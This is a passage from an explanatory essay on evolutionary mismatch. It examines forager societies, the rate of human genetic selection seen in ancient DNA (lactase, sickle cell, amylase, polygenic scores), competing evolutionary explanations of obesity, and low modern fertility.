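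How much contact with neighbors matters depends on the claim. If the San share food and have no chiefs because richer neighbors exploit them, their equality is weak evidence about Pleistocene societies. Trade in iron and ostrich feathers is much less of a problem for a study of blood pressure, unless it also changed people's diet and physical activity.

Farmers and herders may also have pushed foragers onto poor land, which would make recent groups smaller and more mobile than ancient ones. Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe tested this in 2007 by comparing how much plant matter grows in different habitats. In warm climates, foragers' land was about as productive as that of other societies. This finding weakens the objection but does not remove it. Rainforests grow a lot of wood and leaves that people cannot eat, and farmers long ago occupied many of the best riverbanks and coasts.

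### Large, settled and unequal foragers

Those rich places are central to Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki's argument, in *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (2022), that some societies of that period, between about 129,000 and 12,000 years ago, were probably large, settled and unequal. Many researchers assume instead that all humans lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands until farming began. Hoogland and Ploeger, for example, write that humans lived as nomadic hunter-gatherers until 10,000 years ago.

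Part of their case comes from recent foragers who had plenty of food. Peoples of the Pacific Northwest lived in permanent villages, ate salmon and other seafood, and had nobles and slaves. The Calusa of Florida, who fished and did not depend on farming, had a powerful ruler. If rich fisheries produced such societies in recent centuries, similar conditions could have produced them earlier. People in southern Africa were already collecting shellfish more than 100,000 years ago.

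Direct evidence is scarcer. At Sunghir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, mourners buried two children with around 10,000 ivory beads, which must have taken thousands of hours to make. Children cannot have earned such wealth, so the beads may indicate inherited rank, though they could also have had a religious meaning. The sea has risen about 120 meters since the coldest part of the last ice age, so many of the coastal settlements that would provide the best test of the argument are now under water.

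Singh and Glowacki make a good case against assuming that all past hunter-gatherers lived in mobile, egalitarian bands, but they do not show how common the alternatives were. A few chiefdoms would have had little effect on human psychology if nearly everyone's ancestors lived in small bands. Their argument most weakens claims that people are unsuited to hierarchy or permanent settlements. It weakens Kaplan and colleagues' results much less, because even nobles on the Pacific coast had no cars, cigarettes or sugary drinks.

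### Following one people through change

Lea and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They caution that living populations are not ancestral, and they point out that no human group has ever matched its past conditions perfectly, because cultures and surroundings keep changing. They recommend that researchers work with communities whose way of life is changing quickly and compare people within them. Studies of the Turkana have done this to hold ancestry roughly constant.

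This approach doesn't require any group to be typical of foragers, which is useful because subsistence-level populations differ greatly. Only 5 percent of the Tsimane whom Kaplan and colleagues scanned had high blood pressure. Among the Daasanach herders whom Swanson and colleagues examined in Kenya, about a third of those aged 40 or older had it, by nearly the same definition. A researcher who compared Americans only with the Daasanach would find a much smaller mismatch than one who compared them only with the Tsimane. Blood pressure was also higher among Daasanach who lived nearer to a market, and that finding doesn't depend on which population is compared with Americans.

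Researchers can also study people who return to hunting and gathering. In a study that Konner and Eaton describe, the nutritionist Kerin O'Dea arranged for Australian Aboriginal people with type 2 diabetes who had been living in towns to spend seven weeks hunting and gathering in the bush. Their blood sugar and blood fats fell markedly, and their response to insulin improved. There was no control group, and diet, exercise and surroundings all changed together, so the study can't show which change helped. But the same people became healthier within weeks, so neither their genes nor selective survival can explain the improvement.

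The Tsimane may provide a slower version of this test. Calcium takes decades to accumulate in the arteries, so the scans of 2014 and 2015 mostly reflected life before cheap motors and market food. If those changes damage arteries, Tsimane who turn 60 in the 2030s should have more calcium than those who were 60 in the first scans. Researchers would also have to record who still has worms, because towns bring sugar and motors but also medicine and clean water, which reduce worm infections.

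## How fast human genes have followed

How long a mismatch lasts depends on how quickly genes respond after customs change. Yong and colleagues say that mental traits typically take thousands of generations to evolve, and some evolutionary psychologists say that modern people still have stone-age brains. Laland and Brown reply that selection can change a trait substantially in 25 generations. Geneticists can now measure the pace directly from ancient DNA, at least in some parts of the world.

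### The response to selection

Geneticists predict the pace of change with the breeder's equation, which LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives from the resemblance between parents and children. The selection differential *S* is the difference between the average of the individuals who survive to reproduce and the average of their whole generation. Children inherit only part of this difference, and that part is the heritability, *h*². The change from one generation to the next is therefore

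*R* = *h*²*S*.

For a single trait measured in standard deviations, *S* equals the selection gradient, the proportion by which fitness rises with each standard deviation of the trait. With a gradient of 0.16, an individual one standard deviation above average leaves about 16 percent more offspring than the average individual.

Laland and Brown take the figure of 0.16 from a review of 63 studies of wild animals and plants, where it was the median of more than 2,500 estimates. Their calculation implies a heritability of 0.25, so the trait changes by 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in 25 generations. The average individual would then exceed about 84 percent of the original population on that trait. Laland and Brown estimate that this would take humans about 500 years, or 625 if a generation lasts 25 years.

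Selection rarely continues at this rate for long. If it had done so since farming began, about 400 generations ago, the trait would have moved by 16 standard deviations, which is more than a meter for a trait that varies as much as men's height. In *What Limits Directional Selection?*, Kingsolver and Diamond (2011) consider several possible reasons. Selection may reverse from one period or place to another, so gains cancel out. Selection on one trait may oppose selection on a related one, or the trait may already be near its best value, though they found little evidence that either is a major limit. The published gradients may also be too high. If better-fed animals are both larger and more fertile, size will appear to raise fitness, but their offspring will not inherit the extra size that came from food.

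### Milk, famine and disease

The best-known human case is lactase persistence. Babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, because they produce the enzyme lactase, but most people lose this ability in childhood. Many Europeans carry a gene variant that keeps them producing lactase as adults. Laland and Brown cite evidence that dairy farming spread before the genes for digesting milk did, so dairy farming seems to have caused the selection for those genes.

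Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, used 6,899 traces of animal fat in ancient pottery from 554 sites to test many researchers' assumption that milk simply nourished the people who could digest it. The earliest milk residues come from northwest Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC. The European lactase persistence variant first appears in ancient DNA from about 4700 BC and did not become common until about 2000 BC, at least 4,000 years after people began putting milk in pots. A model in which selection was stronger where people used more milk explained the variant's spread no better than one with constant selection.

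Living people also seem to gain little from the variant. Among about 337,000 British adults, 92 percent of those without it mainly drank cow's milk anyway. The variant made no meaningful difference to how long people lived or how many children they had.

Evershed and colleagues therefore suggest that milk harmed people without the variant mainly during famines and disease outbreaks. Undigested lactose can cause diarrhea, which is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving or already losing fluid to an infection. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that farmers can make milk safer by turning it into cheese or yogurt, which contain less lactose. But hungry people are more likely to drink milk fresh. To test the idea, the team used swings in population size as a sign of famine and settlement density as a sign of infection.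 The ancient DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

These ratios are large, but they compare each explanation only with constant selection. Sunlight also fitted the data better than milk use did, as would be expected if people in dark regions needed the calcium in milk. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* reports signs of selection on vitamin D genes in the same period, which supports the calcium explanation. But Evershed and colleagues found that British people with the variant had almost the same vitamin D levels and bone density as those without it.

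If the famine explanation is right, no mismatch between adults and milk would have been apparent in good years. Dairying also does not always lead a population to evolve the variant. *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* (Callaway, 2022) mentions the Mongolian steppe, where milk drinking is widespread although lactose tolerance was never common.

### Sickle cell and malaria

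Selection can act much faster when a disease kills many people, as when malaria killed many West African yam farmers and the sickle cell variant spread among them.

Suppose that people with two copies of the variant die of sickle cell disease before having children, as most did without modern medicine, and that malaria lowers the fitness of people with no copies by a proportion *s*. The variant then stops spreading when its frequency reaches

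*q* = *s* / (1 + *s*).

If the variant settles at 10 percent, *s* must be about 0.11. Selection this strong would raise it from 0.1 percent to 5 percent in about 40 generations, or 1,000 years.

Even so, the sickle cell variant restores little of the fitness lost to malaria. Before the variant appears, malaria lowers the population's fitness by 11 percent. After it has spread as far as it can, malaria lowers fitness by 9 percent and sickle cell disease by another 1 percent. Yam farming may not be the only cause of the variant's spread, since the other Kwa speakers may have differed from the yam farmers in more than their crops.

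### Extra copies of a starch gene

Farming also made many diets starchier. Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that begins to break starch down into sugar, and people differ in how many copies of the amylase gene they carry. In 2024 Davide Bolognini and colleagues reported that farming populations have more copies than populations that fish, hunt or herd. They also analyzed 533 ancient genomes and found that chromosomes with extra copies had become much more common in West Eurasia over the past 12,000 years.

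The first duplications are far older. Feyza Yilmaz and colleagues, also writing in 2024, traced a common three-copy version back as far as 800,000 years. Chromosomes with more than three copies became more common among European farmers within the past 4,000 years. Selection could therefore act on variation that existed before farming began, which is one reason a response can be quick. It is less clear how much the extra copies improve digestion, or whether that is why people who had them left more descendants.

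### Selection in 15,836 ancient people

Until recently, geneticists knew of few such cases. A 2015 scan of ancient DNA found 12 places in the genome under selection, and a 2024 scan found 21. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) found 479 in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*.

The main difficulty is that variants become more common for reasons other than selection. When early farmers moved from southwest Asia into Europe, they brought all their common variants with them, useful or not. Frequencies also drift by chance. Akbari and colleagues analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 living people. They used each person's genetic similarity to all the others to predict which variants that person's population would have, and then asked whether knowing when the person lived improved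 the prediction. For each of 9.7 million variants, they fitted the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + *st* + *g*.

Here *p* is the variant's frequency, α is a constant and *g* is the part that depends on ancestry. Time, *t*, is in units of two generations, so *s* is roughly the fitness advantage of having two copies over having none. If a variant is under steady selection, its *s* is not zero.

Genetic predictors of height seemed to have changed far more than chance could explain, but the trend was no longer significant after correction for ancestry (*p* = 0.21). Earlier scans did not always correct for ancestry well enough. Only 18 of the 38 places they had reported outside the main immune region of the genome passed the new test.

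In each of the 479 places, the probability of selection was above 99 percent. The median selection coefficient (*s*) was 0.86 percent, which would take a variant from 10 percent to about 33 percent in 10,000 years. Akbari and colleagues estimate more than 3,800 episodes of selection in all, most of them too weak to identify individually. Even so, steady selection explains only about 2 percent of the changes in gene frequencies.

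Some variants also reversed direction, rising in frequency and then falling. One version of the gene *TYK2* leaves people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from near zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent, perhaps because different diseases had become common. The paleoanthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), points out that the method assumes constant selection and so probably misses many such reversals.

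### Combinations of variants

Akbari and colleagues also calculated polygenic scores for ancient people, using genetic effects measured in living people. Several average scores changed by around one standard deviation over 10,000 years, including the score for body fat, which fell.

| What the score predicts today | Change in 10,000 years (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
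| Faster walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |

Akbari and colleagues assume 29 years per generation, which makes 10,000 years about 345 generations. A change of one standard deviation over that time averages about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, roughly one-fourteenth of Laland and Brown's rate. With a heritability of 0.25, the gradient would be only about 0.012. People one standard deviation above average would then have had about 1 percent more children than average, a difference that would be very hard to notice in any one generation.

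The comparison is rough because a score only partly predicts a trait. If a score explains 10 percent of the variation in a trait, moving the score by one standard deviation changes the predicted trait by only about a third of a standard deviation. The pace was also uneven, with the scores for schooling, income and intelligence tests changing mostly before 2,000 years ago. The ancient DNA therefore supports Laland and Brown's claim that selection continued after farming began, but it does not support treating their figure as a typical long-term rate.

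### What the scores meant in the past

The change in the schooling score is probably real. Akbari and colleagues found the same change when they used genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry patterns could not have produced a false trend in Europe. Studies that compare relatives gave weaker support (*p* between 0.015 and 0.029).

The effects of these variants on ancient people are much less clear, since Neolithic villagers had no formal schooling. The variants that predict more schooling overlap heavily with those that predict less type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. Scores work less well in populations distant from the one in which researchers measured the effects. They rely partly on genetic markers that lie near the variants that matter, and Hawks notes that the associations between markers and variants can change over time. The Broad Institute's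 *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns against concluding that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

Most of the evidence comes from West Eurasia, though researchers have begun to look elsewhere. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues found 40 signals of selection in 1,862 ancient East Eurasians, and the pattern closely resembled that in the west. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) studied 7,244 people from five regions, including Africa and the Americas, and found 31 signals, many shared between regions. Both samples are much smaller than the West Eurasian one. Hawks expects African evidence to remain scarce because DNA decays faster in warm climates.

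### Shorter lags and newer mismatches

These results weaken the idea that the human mind has not changed since the Stone Age. Variants that influence the brain today have shifted together over the past 10,000 years, and the shift in the schizophrenia score was spread so widely across the genome that it disappeared only after Akbari and colleagues removed 825 regions. But these shifts look like adjustments to old mechanisms, so they do little to weaken Tooby and Cosmides's argument about new mechanisms.

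The results also give mismatch theorists evidence they lacked. When selection steadily favors a variant, people without it leave fewer descendants, so a burst of selection after a change in the way of life suggests that the change left many people poorly adapted. Selection on immune traits became stronger in the Bronze Age, perhaps because people lived in larger populations and closer to animals. Hawks also argues that selection has sped up, partly because new ways of life created new problems and partly because larger populations produce more useful mutations. Populations differ completely at far fewer places in the genome than they would if selection had always been this common and steady, which could mean either that selection sped up or that it fluctuated.

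Traits that evolved to suit farming can also become mismatched. One gene variant rose from almost nothing to about 20 percent in the past 4,000 years, even though it makes people with two copies about 19 times as susceptible to celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten in wheat. Europeans had already been growing wheat for thousands of years by then, so the variant presumably protected them from some infection. If that infection has since become rare, carriers still have the added risk of celiac disease but no longer benefit from the protection, as with *APOL1*.

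Maravall-López and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, mention a hypothesis about asthma that resembles the "old friends" idea. For immune traits that spread recently, the ancestral environment (E1) would be a crowded farming settlement, so comparing modern Europeans with living foragers could give a misleading picture of what changed.

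Industrial conditions are too recent for genes to have adapted much to them. In a century, or about four generations, a trait would change by only 0.16 standard deviations even at Laland and Brown's rate, and by about 0.01 at the rate of the ancient DNA scores. A variant as strongly favored as the one for celiac disease would rise in frequency from 10 percent to just under 11 percent. Any adjustment to cars and year-round sugar so far must have come almost entirely from plasticity or from cultural remedies comparable to city sewers.

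## Obesity and its rival evolutionary explanations

Obesity is the standard human example of mismatch. In the usual account, people evolved to crave sugar and fat when both were scarce, and overeat now that both are cheap. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, object that this explains why obesity has become common but not who becomes obese. In 2014, 34.9 percent of American women were obese, compared with 17.3 percent in Switzerland and 3.0 percent in Japan, although energy-rich food is easy to buy in all three countries. Within rich countries, the people with the least money for food tend to be the heaviest, especially among women. (Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index, or BMI, of 30 or more, where BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters.)

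Several other explanations try to fill this gap. They can be partly true together, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why some people store so much fat | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty genotype | Famines favored genes for storing fat | Variants that raise weight show signs of past selection |
| Drift | Predators stopped killing heavy people, so the genes that limit weight decayed at random | Those variants show no consistent selection |
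| Thrifty phenotype | Poor nutrition before birth prepared the body for scarcity | People undernourished before birth gain more weight amid plenty, but cope better with scarcity |
| Insurance | The body stores fat when food is uncertain | Uncertain food causes weight gain |
| Changed food | New foods lead people to eat more than they use | Changing the food changes how much people eat |

### Famine and the thrifty genotype

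James Neel proposed the thrifty genotype in 1962 to explain why diabetes, a harmful and partly inherited disease, is so common. He suggested that the genes behind it once helped people survive food shortages by storing energy when food was plentiful. Later writers applied the idea to obesity itself. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, find the idea intuitively attractive but say there is almost no evidence for it and a good deal against it.

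One problem with the thrifty gene hypothesis is that it predicts more obesity than we observe. If famines had given carriers of a thrifty variant even a 1 percent advantage throughout the human past, the variant would have become nearly universal in about 36,000 years. Almost everyone with plenty of food should then be fat, but about a third of American adults in the 2000s were neither overweight nor obese.

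Genetic scans don't support it either. In 2016 Guanlin Wang and John Speakman looked for signs of past selection at 115 variants associated with BMI. They found such signs at nine, compared with about six expected by chance, and at five of the nine, selection had favored the version linked to leanness.

The best candidate for a thrifty variant comes from the Pacific, where famine may have been a particular danger on long sea voyages. It is a variant of the gene *CREBRF* that is almost unknown outside the Pacific Islands but accounts for about 26 percent of the copies of the gene in Samoans, according to *Limited Metabolic Effect of the CREBRFR457Q Obesity Variant in Mice*. At that frequency, about 45 percent of Samoans carry at least one copy. The variant raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold but lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes.

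There is fairly good evidence that selection favored the variant. When a variant spreads quickly, the DNA around it has little time to be reshuffled, so carriers share an unusually long stretch of identical DNA. Researchers first found this pattern in Samoans. Miwa, Isshiki and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic and single-locus selection on BMI during Polynesian expansion*, found it again in 22 Tongans and estimated that the variant had spread over roughly the past 100 generations, about when people were settling the remote Pacific.

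It is much less clear that selection favored the variant because it stores fat. Lea and colleagues report that it reduced energy use and increased fat storage in cultured cells. But *A murine model of the human CREBRFR457Q obesity-risk variant* reports that mice with the equivalent variant showed no change in energy balance under nutritional stress. *The impact of CREBRF rs373863828 Pacific-variant on infant body composition* explains that human carriers have a higher BMI but a leaner body composition, and that they release more insulin in response to sugar. Selection may therefore have favored muscle or better control of blood sugar. A thrifty gene as Neel described it should also raise the risk of diabetes, but this variant lowers it.

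The variant also can't explain most obesity in Samoa. *Exploring the Paradoxical Relationship of a Creb 3 Regulatory Factor Missense Variant* reports that 65.1 percent of women and 41.2 percent of men there were obese in 2013, even by a stricter Polynesian BMI cutoff of 32. If 45 percent of people carry the variant and have 1.3 times the usual risk, it accounts for only about an eighth of cases. The paper attributes the rise in obesity largely to imported food and less farm work.

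### Predators and the upper limit on weight

Speakman argues instead that natural selection never favored obesity. Speakman and Elmquist propose that the body defends two limits instead of one ideal weight. Below the lower limit, hunger increases and the body saves energy, which protects against starvation. Above the upper limit, appetite falls, which once kept people light enough to escape predators. Between the two, the body hardly regulates weight. As this model would predict, Americans gain about 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays and do not lose it afterward.

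According to this hypothesis, weapons and group living made predators much less dangerous to human ancestors, perhaps 2 million years ago. Mutations that raised the upper limit on body weight were then no longer selected against, so their frequencies changed by chance. In a population with 10,000 breeding members, a variant with a frequency of 50% typically shifts by only about 0.35 percentage points in one generation, but by about 15 points over 2,000 generations. With many such variants, some people would inherit a low limit and others a high one. When food became plentiful, each person would gain weight until they reached their own limit. This would explain why some people stay thin even when food is plentiful, which the thrifty genotype hypothesis does not explain.

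The hypothesis fits the lack of consistent selection in the 2016 scan. But the holiday weight gain only supports the idea that the body tolerates some extra fat, which could also be explained by the different risks of being too thin and too fat. Starvation kills quickly while extra weight usually does its damage slowly, so selection should always have acted more strongly against having too little fat. Nettle and colleagues also doubt that extra weight ever became harmless, because it would have made people slower at foraging and fighting even without predators.

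Ancient DNA evidence fits neither genetic hypothesis well. Akbari and colleagues found that selection over the past 10,000 years lowered the average polygenic score for body fat in Europe and the Near East. If famines had kept favoring fat people, the score should have risen, especially among farmers who depended on a few crops. If extra fat had made no difference to fitness, the score should have changed without a consistent trend.

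The result counts more heavily against the thrifty genotype hypothesis, because the trend is the opposite of what it predicts. But the result covers only one region and a small part of human history. The score may also mean little for ancient people, because a variant that makes people fatter today by increasing their appetite for snacks might have had no effect on weight in a Neolithic village. The result doesn't affect the two explanations based on plasticity, since under both, the same genes produce different bodies in different conditions.

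Miwa and colleagues likewise report recent selection for lower BMI in Tongans, based on about 1,000 variants. This is weak support because they relied on effects measured in East Asians. All 12 of their analyses, which also covered traits such as platelet count, pointed toward lower values, so a bias in the method could be responsible.

### Hunger before birth

In 1992, Nicholas Hales and David Barker proposed the thrifty phenotype hypothesis, that poor nutrition in the womb leaves the body badly equipped to handle abundant food. In the adaptive version, the fetus responds to poor nutrition as a sign of future scarcity and develops to suit it. *Fetal Growth Restriction and Its Metabolism-Related Long-Term Outcomes* describes a proposed mechanism in which early undernutrition changes the activity of certain genes without altering their sequence, which disturbs appetite and promotes the growth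 of fat tissue.

Early hardship seems to have lasting effects on weight. Nettle and colleagues describe experiments on starlings that had to compete hard for food as nestlings. As adults, they ate more, were less choosy about food and were heavy for their skeletal size. But damage to the system that controls appetite could have the same result. If the body instead treats early hunger as a forecast of later scarcity, people who went hungry early in life should cope better when food is scarce again. Finnish church records showed no such benefit in survival.

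If the body forecasts adult conditions from early ones, people who grew up with little and became adults amid plenty should also be less healthy than people who always had plenty. Studies of industrializing populations have reached mixed conclusions about this prediction, according to Lea and colleagues, and the results from the Turkana went against it.

### Fat as insurance

Under the insurance hypothesis, obesity also results from adaptive plasticity, but the cue is uncertainty about food at any age. If an animal finds food in each period with probability *p*, the chance that it finds nothing for *k* periods in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.9, the chance that the next two periods are both empty is 1 percent. When *p* is 0.6, the chance that the next five are all empty is about the same, so the animal needs much larger reserves to be equally safe. But a heavier animal also needs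 more energy and moves less easily. Nettle and colleagues weighed these drawbacks against the risk of starvation in a mathematical model and found that the best amount of fat rises as food becomes less certain.

To see whether people follow this rule, they combined 125 papers that compared body weight with food insecurity, which researchers measure by asking, for example, whether people worry that their food will run out before they can buy more. Overall, food-insecure people had 21 percent higher odds of being overweight or obese, but the result varied greatly between groups:

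- **Women in rich countries** had about 52 percent higher odds. If 40 percent of food-secure women in some city were overweight, about 50 percent of food-insecure women would be.
- **Men in rich countries** showed almost no difference (3 percent higher odds, and compatible with zero).
- **Children**, and people in low- and middle-income countries, showed no clear difference on average.

Poverty could cause both food insecurity and obesity, but their association was only slightly weaker in studies that adjusted for income and similar factors. Correcting for negative results that probably went unpublished reduced the overall estimate by about a third.

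The missing effect in men is a serious problem for a hypothesis that should apply to both sexes. Nettle and colleagues suggest that extra weight was more harmful to ancestral men, who ranged farther and fought more. In their model, if the harm is large enough, men's weight doesn't respond to food insecurity, but men are also extremely lean in all conditions. In reality, men's weights have risen as steeply as women's. They conclude that something else must explain male obesity, and that it may well contribute to female obesity too. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, a survey in an upper-middle-income country, found a higher risk with severe food insecurity and no difference between the sexes, so the missing effect in men may not be universal.

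Poorer countries are easier to explain because food there often contains less energy per mouthful, so people whose supply is uncertain may be unable to build up reserves. In Trinidad and Tobago, food-insecure people were no heavier than others but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight. Nettle and colleagues therefore accept that the hypothesis also needs a mismatch explanation, in which an old response to uncertainty produces obesity only where cheap food is unusually rich in energy.

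Experiments on birds provide the best evidence that food insecurity causes weight gain. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) describes a 19-week study in which researchers took food away from starlings for five hours at random times on five days a week. These birds became about 2.7 percent heavier than birds with constant access to food, although they ate slightly less. They also regrew feathers more slowly, which suggests that they used less energy to maintain their bodies.

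A gain of 3 percent is far from obesity, and zebra finches did not gain weight in similar experiments. Nobody has randomly assigned people to full food insecurity. Food-insecure women in rich countries generally don't report eating more calories at home, though people often underreport what they eat. When researchers let American adults eat freely from vending machines for three days, the food-insecure ones ate about 700 more kilocalories a day than the others.

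### Energy use among foragers and office workers

If modern people are fat mainly because they sit still, foragers should use much more energy than they do. In *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012) tested this with 30 Hadza adults in Tanzania, who drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the rates at which they leave shows how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and so how much energy they use.

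| | Hadza women | Western women | Hadza men | Western men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used per day (kilocalories) | 1,877 | 2,347 | 2,649 | 3,053 |
| Weight (kilograms) | 43 | 74 | 51 | 81 |
| Body fat | 21% | 38% | 14% | 23% |

The Hadza used less energy because they are smaller. The team found no difference in energy use after adjusting for age and fat-free body mass, even though Hadza men walked 11.4 kilometers a day and women 5.8. With a sample this size, the team would probably have detected a difference of about 4 percent in women or 8 percent in men. Active people may compensate by spending less energy on other bodily processes.

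*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from foragers to city dwellers. After adjusting for body size, total energy use was about 6 percent lower in the most economically developed populations than in the least developed, but energy used for activity was not significantly lower. Differences in energy use could account for at most about a tenth of the extra body fat in richer populations. A lack of exercise seems to explain little of the rise in obesity, though exercise still protects the heart.

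That leaves food as the likely main cause, though McGrosky and colleagues concluded this largely by elimination. In the 25 populations with data on diet, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food (industrial products with many ingredients) made up a larger share of calories. Meat consumption had no such link. The comparison cannot show that ultra-processed food caused the extra body fat, because such food arrives along with many other changes.

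In a 2019 feeding trial, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a clinic for four weeks, eating ultra-processed meals for two weeks and minimally processed meals for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on each diet contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fiber, and participants could eat as much or as little as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the minimally processed diet they lost 0.9 kilograms.

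The trial was short and small, but the random order of the diets and the controlled meals make it strong evidence that the kind of food affects how much people eat. The effect depends on which ultra-processed foods people eat. In a British trial that Samuel Dicken and colleagues published in 2025, 55 adults followed a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, and both diets met national guidelines for healthy eating. People lost about 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed one.

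### Do people crave sugar and fat because they were scarce?

There is strong evidence that people like sweet and fatty food, and good evidence that modern food makes many of them eat too much. It is less certain that sugar was scarce in the past. Pontzer and colleagues note that many foragers get a large share of their calories from honey in some seasons. Fat may have been harder to find, since foragers and small-scale farmers often eat less of it than Americans do, but its scarcity in a region with lean game doesn't mean it was scarce in a region with fatty fish.

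Even if both were scarce, scarcity may not be the reason people like them. Foragers who choose the foods that yield the most energy per hour of work have more time for other things, in good years as well as bad. A taste for energy-rich food could therefore have evolved without famine. The claim that famine produced the craving is an assumption, and the genetic evidence provides little support for it.

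How much the craving contributes to obesity is also uncertain. In Hall's trial, both diets offered equal amounts of sugar and fat, and people rated the meals as about equally pleasant, but they ate more of the ultra-processed ones. They also ate them faster, perhaps because the food was softer and its solid parts held more energy per gram. If so, the relevant mismatch may be between modern food and the signals that prompt people to stop eating. Researchers could test this by giving people meals with the same ingredients but different textures and measuring how much they eat.

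## Low fertility as a test of adaptive behavior

Selection acts on differences in reproduction, so small families are the hardest fact to explain for anyone who thinks modern behavior is adaptive. Researchers usually have to guess how diet or impatience affects a person's number of descendants, but they can count children directly. Animals generally have more young when food is plentiful, yet people in the richest societies in history have fewer children than almost anyone before them.

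### How far birth rates have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world rate at 2.3, down from 3.3 around 1990. More than half of countries were below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for the European Union in 2024. A Russian news report, АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), gives 0.87 for Singapore in 2025. Mann's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports that the American birth rate is the lowest ever recorded.

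At a fertility rate of 1.34, each generation is about 64 percent as large as the one before. Without migration, 100 people would have about 26 great-grandchildren between them, or about 7 at Singapore's rate.

The UN's latest projection, from 2024, has world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. This may be too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility is already at or below replacement and population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Wood Mackenzie (2026) reports that China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025 and is now 9.6 million lower than the UN projected.

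In 2006 Laland and Brown expected that the human population would not fall. World population is still growing, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. But according to the UN, the population peaked before 2024 in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28 percent of the world's people. If past population growth is evidence that people build environments that suit them, a decline despite abundant resources must count as evidence against this.

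### Why people have fewer children

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, compares a dozen evolutionary hypotheses and asks of each whether it treats low fertility as adaptive. These are the main ones:

| Hypothesis | Why families shrink | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lag | People evolved to want sex and status, and contraception separates sex from births | No |
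| Investment in skills | Jobs reward education, so parents spend more on each child | No |
| Status competition | People give up children to win prestigious positions | No |
| Imitation of the successful | People copy the habits of those who got ahead with small families | No |
| Lineage survival | Small, well-off families last longer over many generations | Yes |
| Risk compensation | Parents have extra children when many might die, and fewer when most survive | Yes |

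Contraception is the simplest explanation for low fertility. It makes small families easier to have but doesn't explain why people want them. An evolved desire for sex was enough to produce children as long as sex usually led to births. However, fertility fell in many places before modern contraceptives existed, and Colleran notes that withdrawal was often critical. Jaeggi, Martin and colleagues (2022) report in *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline* that 82 percent of couples who married in Basel in 1921 and 1922 had two children or fewer. Some used early mechanical and chemical methods, but the pill was still decades away.

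One possible reason is that parents trade the number of children for investment in each. The ornithologist David Lack argued in 1947 that birds lay as many eggs as will give them the most surviving young, because chicks in an overcrowded nest starve. For people, suppose a couple has *n* children, and each of those has *q*(*n*) children in turn. The couple then has

*n* × *q*(*n*)

grandchildren. Having two children instead of four raises this number only if it more than doubles how many children each of them has.

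The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that modern parents handle this trade-off badly. People evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children because these once led to more surviving descendants. Modern jobs reward long, expensive training, so parents keep investing in each child, although nearly all children now survive and few people are too poor to reproduce. On this view, people keep seeking status even though it no longer leads to more descendants.

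Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, doubt that our ancestors limited births for their children's sake. In populations with high birth and death rates, more births often meant that a larger share of children died, but only one of the studies they review found that the largest families had fewer surviving children in total. Children worked, relatives helped raise them, and parents could do little about many causes of death. Where brothers competed for inherited land or livestock, parents usually favored one heir instead of having fewer sons. Modern family planning is therefore not just an exaggerated form of an ancestral habit, and it is unclear which evolved mechanism produces it.

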